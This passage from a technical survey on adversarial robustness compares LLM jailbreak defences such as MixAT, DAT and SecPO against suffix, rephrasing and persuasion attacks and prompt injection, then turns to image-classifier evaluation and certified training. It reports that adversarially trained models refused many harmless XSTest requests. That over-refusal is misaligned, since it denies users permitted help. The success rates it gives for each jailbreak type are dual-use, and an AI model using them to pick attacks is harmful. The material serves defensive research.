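| Llama3.1-8B | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 52.5 |

On Mistral-7B, suffix attacks still succeeded on 40% of requests. Each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in these tables mean little, but the gap between MixAT and training on one source is far too large to be noise.

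### Composing the sources or summing their losses

Dékány and colleagues also trained Zephyr-7B with α at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. MixAT had the lower at-least-one rate at eight of them. Averaging over all nine gives these success rates (%):

| Method | Persuasion | Iterative rephrasing | Suffix | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualAT | 6.7 | 22.8 | 17.5 | 37.8 |
| MixAT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 13.9 |

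DualAT uses each training batch for either rephrased requests or continuous perturbations, so training more on one means training less on the other. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the success rate of iterative rephrasing attacks from 35% to zero but raised that of suffix attacks from 15% to 30%. MixAT perturbs the embeddings in every batch, so it largely avoids this trade-off.

The extreme values of α test each ingredient separately. Training on continuous perturbations of the original requests gave an at-least-one rate of 75.0%, and training on unperturbed rephrasings gave 77.5%. Training on continuous perturbations of the rephrasings gave 12.5%. Neither source does much alone, but together they remove most of the vulnerability, even though the test attacks did not combine them. This is probably because the perturbations around a rephrased request approximate many similar wordings that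 were not in the training data.

MixAT runs more continuous attacks than DualAT at the same α, which could give it an advantage. But at α = 0.1, DualAT runs them in 90% of batches, and its at-least-one rate was still 47.5%, compared with 22.5% for MixAT.

### Cost and effect on usefulness

Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for continuous training and $192 for an earlier method that trains on suffix attacks. MixAT took about 50% more computation per step than continuous training, and was cheaper only because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760.

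Adding suffix attacks to a tenth of the training mix lowered the at-least-one rate from 15.0% to 7.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 25.0% to 15.0% on Llama3-8B. It also increased training compute about eightfold, and the slow text search accounted for most of that compute even though training seldom used it.

MixAT's effect on usefulness depends on the benchmark. The table shows scores before and after MixAT on three: MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test; MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers; and XSTest, which measures how many harmless requests the model answers when their wording might look harmful.

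| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 56.2 → 55.8 | 61.4 → 54.3 | 98.8 → 74.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 60.8 → 59.1 | 73.3 → 55.6 | 98.0 → 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7 → 75.6 | 85.3 → 62.3 | 99.2 → 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 → 80.7 | 85.4 → 70.3 | 98.8 → 47.2 |

The models kept their knowledge but gave worse open-ended answers, and three of the four refused more than half of the harmless requests on XSTest. Continuous training alone caused similar over-refusal on those three, with XSTest scores between 42% and 52%. Scaling down the weight changes that MixAT made can partly restore usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, keeping between half and all of each change gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

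### Tests and extensions in 2026

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) kept MixAT's attacks but gave more weight to the requests with the highest losses, using the same kind of logarithmic formula as the pessimistic reweighting described earlier. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 3.1% to 1.25% on Llama3-8B and from 1.25% to zero on Zephyr-7B. These are differences of a few requests. The tests also left out persuasion and iterative rephrasing, the attacks MixAT was meant to stop.

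Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They produced varied, natural-sounding requests with a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts to fit a given response. Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies continuous perturbations to such prompts. The table gives attack success rates (%) on Llama3-8B for 100 harmful behaviours. The last column also counts plain requests, and the MixAT model is the version trained with suffixes.

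| Training | Suffix | Iterative rephrasing | Random variations | Generated prompts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

MixAT's low failure rate therefore did not extend to a new kind of rephrasing. On Qwen2.5-14B, its at-least-one rate was 75%, compared with 18% for DAT. Hu and colleagues attribute this to MixAT's training prompts, which cover too few of the ways people can phrase a harmful request. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of the generated-prompt attack from 54% to 22%.

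DAT had an advantage in this comparison because the attack on which the methods differed most generates prompts the same way DAT's training does. On the other attacks, MixAT did about as well or slightly better. The results also support MixAT's central idea of composing continuous perturbations with generated prompts. Either one alone left an at-least-one rate of 88%, but composing them reduced it to 36%.

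*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) also identifies coverage as the problem. It studies perturbations of a model's internal layers and finds that existing training produces too narrow a range of behaviour. It proposes learning several different perturbations instead of one strong one.

Better coverage of prompts may not be enough. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) argues that training on a fixed refusal teaches a model how to begin its answer, but not how to recover once it has started to comply. Its method lets the model write its own answer under attack and trains it to match, at each token, the predictions it would make after seeing the original request. The method gave lower at-least-one rates than DAT on two models, though over-refusal remained. MixAT also trains on a fixed refusal, so it probably has the same weakness.

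Training only on attacks found by text search has worked better for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found continuous perturbations ineffective against prompt injection and trained instead on text attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas MixAT needed less than two hours on one H200 for a model of the same size.

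Chen and colleagues then reused the attacks, with a new loss function, to train Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model. Three adaptive attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on average against the trained model, compared with 92.6% against the best earlier defence of this type, and the training did not noticeably reduce the model's usefulness. The published tests of MixAT, by contrast, all used models from 2024 or earlier with at most 32 billion parameters.

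The robustness of current frontier models still depends on the type of text attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Of the prompts each model answered, iterative search succeeded on 9.7% to 12.1%, depending on the model, and one-shot persuasion succeeded on 0.7% to 9.5%. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust overall.

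## Measuring and certifying robustness to several sources

Union accuracy is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly under every source. It depends on whether the sources cause errors on the same examples or different ones, which neither the separate accuracies nor their average can show.

### Union accuracy and average accuracy

Suppose a model has accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% under three sources, an average of 70%. An example counts towards union accuracy only if the model is correct on it under all three sources, so union accuracy cannot exceed 60%. It reaches 60% if every example that fails under the first or second source also fails under the third.

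For the lower limit, the three sources defeat 20%, 30% and 40% of the examples. If no example fails under more than one source, the failures add up to 90% and union accuracy is 10%. Any overlap between the failures raises it. In general, for n sources with accuracies a_1 to a_n,

max(0, a_1 + … + a_n − (n − 1)) ≤ union accuracy ≤ min(a_1, …, a_n)

If the failures were independent, union accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6%. On real images the failures usually overlap much more, probably because an image near a class boundary is vulnerable to every attack. For the MSD model that Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, union accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.5 points below its lowest accuracy under any single norm.

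The two measures can rank models differently. In the same experiments, the AVG model had a slightly higher average than the MSD model (50.7% against 50.2%), but its union accuracy was five points lower (36.6% against 41.6%). Union accuracies from different sets of attacks are not comparable, as with the at-least-one rate for language models.

### A procedure for judging a trained model

1. Fix the sources, budgets and test images in advance, and keep at least one type of attack out of both training and tuning.
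2. Run several attacks for each source on the same images. Count an image as robust to a source only if all of that source's attacks fail on it.
3. Check each source for signs that its attacks are too weak, and replace any that are.
4. Run composed attacks for sources that can act on the same input.
5. Test single-source models of the same size with the same attacks.

Step 2 requires recording the results for each image, because different attacks may succeed on different images. If one attack fools the model on images 1 and 2 and another fools it on images 2 and 3, the model has failed on three images, although each attack found only two.

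A report on the model should then contain these figures:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Performance when nothing is wrong |
| Accuracy under each source | The model's weakest source |
| Union accuracy | Resistance to an attacker who picks one source per input |
| Accuracy under composed attacks | Resistance to an attacker who combines sources |
| Gap to the single-source model, for each source | Robustness lost by training on several sources |

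An average is also useful if the sources arise by accident, provided the report states the weights and explains why they reflect how often each source occurs.

### How weak attacks mislead

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, and the bound can be very loose. The ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 model described earlier scored 90.8% under ℓ1 PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. Running PGD for longer than in training did not reveal the problem, even with twice as many steps and ten random restarts. The PGD score was suspiciously high, less than two percentage points below the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

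Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, traced part of the weakness of ℓ1 PGD to the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Earlier versions projected a perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the image to this range, which can leave much of the allowed perturbation unused.

For example, suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.6, and a step tries to add 0.8 and 0.4. Projection onto the ball reduces the changes to 0.5 and 0.1. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping then leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.1, which use a third of the budget. Projecting onto both constraints together gives 0.1 and 0.4, which stays within the budget and keeps the full change to the second pixel.

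The pixel limits also affect the direction of the search. Without them, the steepest ℓ1 step puts the whole budget of 12 on one value, but no pixel value can change by more than 1. Croce and Hein showed that the best step within the limits changes more than 24 values on average for random images. Their attack starts by changing a fifth of all values, then gradually narrows the search. It lowered accuracy more in 25 steps than the older attacks did in 100.

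Training on the older attacks often fails completely. Croce and Hein suspect that these attacks always change a similar number of pixels, and that the model therefore learns to resist only that pattern. Training on their own attack produced a model with 60.3% accuracy under ℓ1 AutoAttack. Five other attacks together lowered this to 59.7%, so even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

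Standard PGD has weaknesses in the other norms too. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as two causes of failure. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If a two-class model scores the correct class 20 higher than the other class, the other class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no prediction but lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD stops moving.

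AutoAttack combines four attacks to avoid these failures:

- PGD with an automatic step size and cross-entropy.
- The same search with a loss based on the ratio of score differences, which does not change when the scores are rescaled.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10 points lower for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one.

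### Checking each source for gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of nine defences at a leading conference relied on gradient masking, which hides damaging perturbations from gradient-based attacks. Some used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the input through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

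They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

A developer should check for these signs under each source, because a model can mask its gradients for one norm and not for another, as the ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks described earlier did. The unlimited test also needs a different budget for each norm. Changing every pixel value by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy must fall to the level of guessing. For a CIFAR-10 image, this requires a budget of 0.5 in ℓ∞, 27.7 in ℓ2 or 1,536 in ℓ1. The test does not work for rotations, since an image can remain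 recognisable at any angle.

One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's ℓ1 tests shows why the gradient-free check matters. Its accuracy was 79.4% on unaltered images and between 72% and 79% under three gradient-based attacks, but the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%.

Overlapping perturbation sets provide another way to check whether an attack is strong enough. The ℓ1 ball of radius 12 contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 12/√3072 = 0.22, so any ℓ2 attack with that budget is also a valid ℓ1 attack. If it succeeds on an image where the ℓ1 attack failed, the ℓ1 attack was too weak.

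Passing these checks does not prove that the gradients are useful. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed by counterexample that the five signs are not a conclusive test. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. Plotting the loss around a few images can also help reveal masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), such a plot showed a spiky surface that became much smoother when the researchers turned off the model's randomness.

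### MultiRobustBench and held-out attacks

MultiRobustBench, a benchmark Dai and colleagues published in 2023, tests CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types are changes bounded by each of the three norms, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, two attacks on the JPEG representation, and changes bounded by a measure of perceptual similarity.

Its main measure is the competitiveness ratio, which compares a model with a specialist on each attack P:

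CR(P) = 100 × (model's accuracy under P) / (specialist's accuracy under P)

The specialist is an 18-layer network trained on P alone. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over the 180 attacks, and the other by their lowest ratio. If the specialists for the earlier example had accuracies of 90%, 70% and 75%, the model's ratios would be 89, 100 and 80, with an average of 90 and a minimum of 80. A ratio can exceed 100 because the model may be larger than the specialist or have more training data.

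Among the 16 models in the 2023 results, the best average ratio was 67.8 and the best minimum was 3.3. A ratio of 3.3 means that some attack left the model with at most 3.3% accuracy, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The minimum is also more lenient than union accuracy, because it is calculated from one attack at a time and doesn't reflect whether different attacks defeat different images.

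The other measure, the stability constant, captures sudden drops in accuracy. It compares each training attack P with every attack Q of similar strength, where strength s is the specialist's error, and takes the largest value of

|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| / |s(P) − s(Q)|

A large value means that an attack only slightly stronger than one in training can reduce accuracy far more. However, the ratio becomes very large when two strengths are almost equal, so small errors in estimating the strengths can change it greatly. For example, a 19-point difference in accuracy between attacks whose strengths differ by 0.01 points gives a ratio of 1,900, which is about the value for the model that leads the average ranking.

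None of the 16 models had trained on all the attacks, so every score partly reflects attacks held out of training. Such attacks matter because a developer cannot list every attack a deployed system will face. Spatial distortions were the hardest, and no model had an average ratio above 38.5 on elastic warping.

Testing on held-out attacks can also reveal harm that doesn't show in an average. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on perceptual attacks for longer, its average ratio rose but its lowest ratio fell, because the model became more vulnerable to elastic warping. Adding a million synthetic images improved the average ratio but had little effect on the lowest.

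Extra data also complicates comparisons between training methods. A model trained on three norms had an average ratio of 63.5, or 67.8 with extra data. A model trained on ℓ2 alone, with a million synthetic images, scored 65.4.

A held-out attack should differ from the training attacks in type, not just in size. It stops being held out once a developer uses its results to choose a setting or a checkpoint. If few attack types are available, a developer can train several times, leaving out a different type each time.

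Existing benchmarks cover parts of the procedure. *RobustBench* (2020) offers many models for comparison, but ranks them one norm at a time. CARBEN tests compositions of ℓ∞ noise with rotations and colour changes, though Dai and colleagues consider its transformations weaker than attacks that alter each pixel separately. MultiRobustBench has the widest range of attacks but omits Square Attack from its norm tests to save time, so it may overrate models that mask their gradients. Neither MultiRobustBench nor RobustBench ranks models by union accuracy, so developers have to compute it themselves.

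### What a certificate guarantees

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. If a model has 30% certified accuracy and 45% accuracy under attack for the same set of allowed perturbations, its true robust accuracy is somewhere between the two.

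Interval bound propagation is a simple way to obtain certificates. It replaces each input value with the range an attacker can reach and computes the resulting range at every layer. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, each with an error of up to 0.1. Their sum lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and their difference (the first minus the second) between −0.1 and 0.3. If the next layer subtracts the difference from the sum, the method gives a range of 0.4 to 1.2. But the result is twice the second input, so it can only lie between 0.6 and 1.0. The method misses this because it treats the sum and the difference as independent.

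A low certified accuracy can come from the verification method as well as the model. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), one verifier certified 42% of MNIST images for a network trained with a different type of bound, but more than 80% for a network trained with the verifier's own type.

A certificate for one norm gives only a weak guarantee for another. The table shows the largest budgets that such a certificate implies for other norms on a CIFAR-10 image.

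| Certificate | Guaranteed ℓ1 budget | Guaranteed ℓ2 budget | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, budget 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The ℓ∞ certificate covers changes of only 0.031 to each pixel value, but an attacker can put the whole ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget on one value. The certificate therefore guarantees robustness to only a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget and less than a three-hundredth of the usual ℓ1 budget.

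Croce and Hein's (2019) *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* combines ℓ1 and ℓ∞ certificates to guarantee robustness in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. Because a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, the paper's training penalty pushes the edges of the linear pieces and the boundaries between classes away from each training image, measured in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Where one linear piece contains both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls around an image, the guarantee extends to the set described earlier for affine classifiers, and so to the larger ℓ2 ball inside it.

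Most certified training still deals with one norm at a time. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), which certifies predictions by adding random noise to the input, reports results for each norm separately and compares its method with only two earlier methods for each of ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

### How CURE trains for two norms

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, developed CURE, a set of methods for certified ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness. They start from a formula for the union error of two sources q and r, where r has the larger error:

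R_union = R_r + R_align

The alignment error R_align is the share of examples on which the model withstands r but not q. If the error is 40% under r and 30% under q, the alignment error can be anything from zero to 30%, so the union error is between 40% and 70%. Training can reduce the union error by improving robustness to the source with the higher error or by making the failures under the two sources overlap more.

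For each norm, CURE uses this loss:

1. Search for an adversarial example x′ in a slightly reduced ball.
2. Use interval bound propagation to compute score ranges for a small box around x′.
3. Compute ln(1 + Σ exp(u_i − l_y)), where l_y is the lowest possible score of the correct class and u_i is the highest possible score of each other class i.

If l_y is 2.0 and the two other classes have upper bounds of 1.5 and 0.5, the loss is ln(1 + e^−0.5 + e^−1.5) = 0.60. Both exponents are negative, so the prediction is certified within the small box. The box does not cover the whole ball, so a separate verifier has to certify the model after training.

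Three basic versions of CURE combine the two losses in ways similar to AVG, MAX and SAT. CURE-Joint takes a weighted sum, CURE-Max takes the larger loss, and CURE-Random uses each norm on half of every batch.

CURE-Scratch adds a bound alignment term to the CURE-Max loss. For images that the bounds certify under one norm, this term converts the score differences u_i − l_y under each norm into probabilities and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. CURE-Scratch also adds the useful part of an ordinary training update, as *RAMP* does. CURE-Finetune applies bound alignment to a model already trained for ℓ∞ certification.

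The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 budget is a twelfth of the usual one.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 36.3 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 75.8 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Joint | 51.3 | 38.6 | 34.0 | 23.9 | 21.4 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 33.9 | 16.8 |
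| CURE-Random | 53.0 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 24.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 29.3 |

All the CURE versions are much better than training on one norm. CURE-Finetune has the highest union accuracy, but it misclassifies almost 60% of unaltered images.

Bound alignment seems to help mainly by strengthening the weakest norm. From CURE-Max to CURE-Scratch, union accuracy rises by 9.5 points, and accuracy on the weakest norm, ℓ2, rises by 8.6. The gap between the two narrows by only 0.9 points, so greater overlap among the failures contributed little.

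On MNIST, union accuracy rose from 38.5% with ℓ∞ training to 70.5% with CURE-Scratch. On Tiny-ImageNet, the simpler CURE-Random had the highest union accuracy, 23.5%, compared with 12.9% for ℓ∞ training.

### What remains uncertified

Certificates for separate sources do not cover combinations of them, because the sum of two perturbations can lie outside both certified sets. Certifying robustness to a composed attack requires bounds that hold over the whole set of combined perturbations.

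Jiang and colleagues certified two such combinations, but only for very small changes. The first allowed rotations of up to 2 degrees with 2% shearing. The second allowed 1% scaling, 1 degree of rotation, a 1% change in contrast and a brightness change of 0.001. CURE-Joint had a certified accuracy of 41.4% on the first and 28.2% on the second, compared with 33.2% and 23.3% for ℓ∞ training. For patches of 2 × 2 pixels on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy was 16.0%.

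Their tests did not include fog, snow, blur or elastic warping, which are harder to certify because a proof requires an exact description of every image the source can produce. Larger ℓ1 budgets also remain difficult. Jiang and colleagues note that ℓ1 certification has looser bounds, takes more computation and has less mature tools than ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certification.

For language models, they considered full certification infeasible even for BERT, a small model by current standards. They trained BERT with CURE to classify the sentiment of film reviews and, instead of certifying it, tested it with two word-substitution attacks. Its accuracy was 28.4% under one attack and 17.6% under the other, and stronger attacks could lower both figures.
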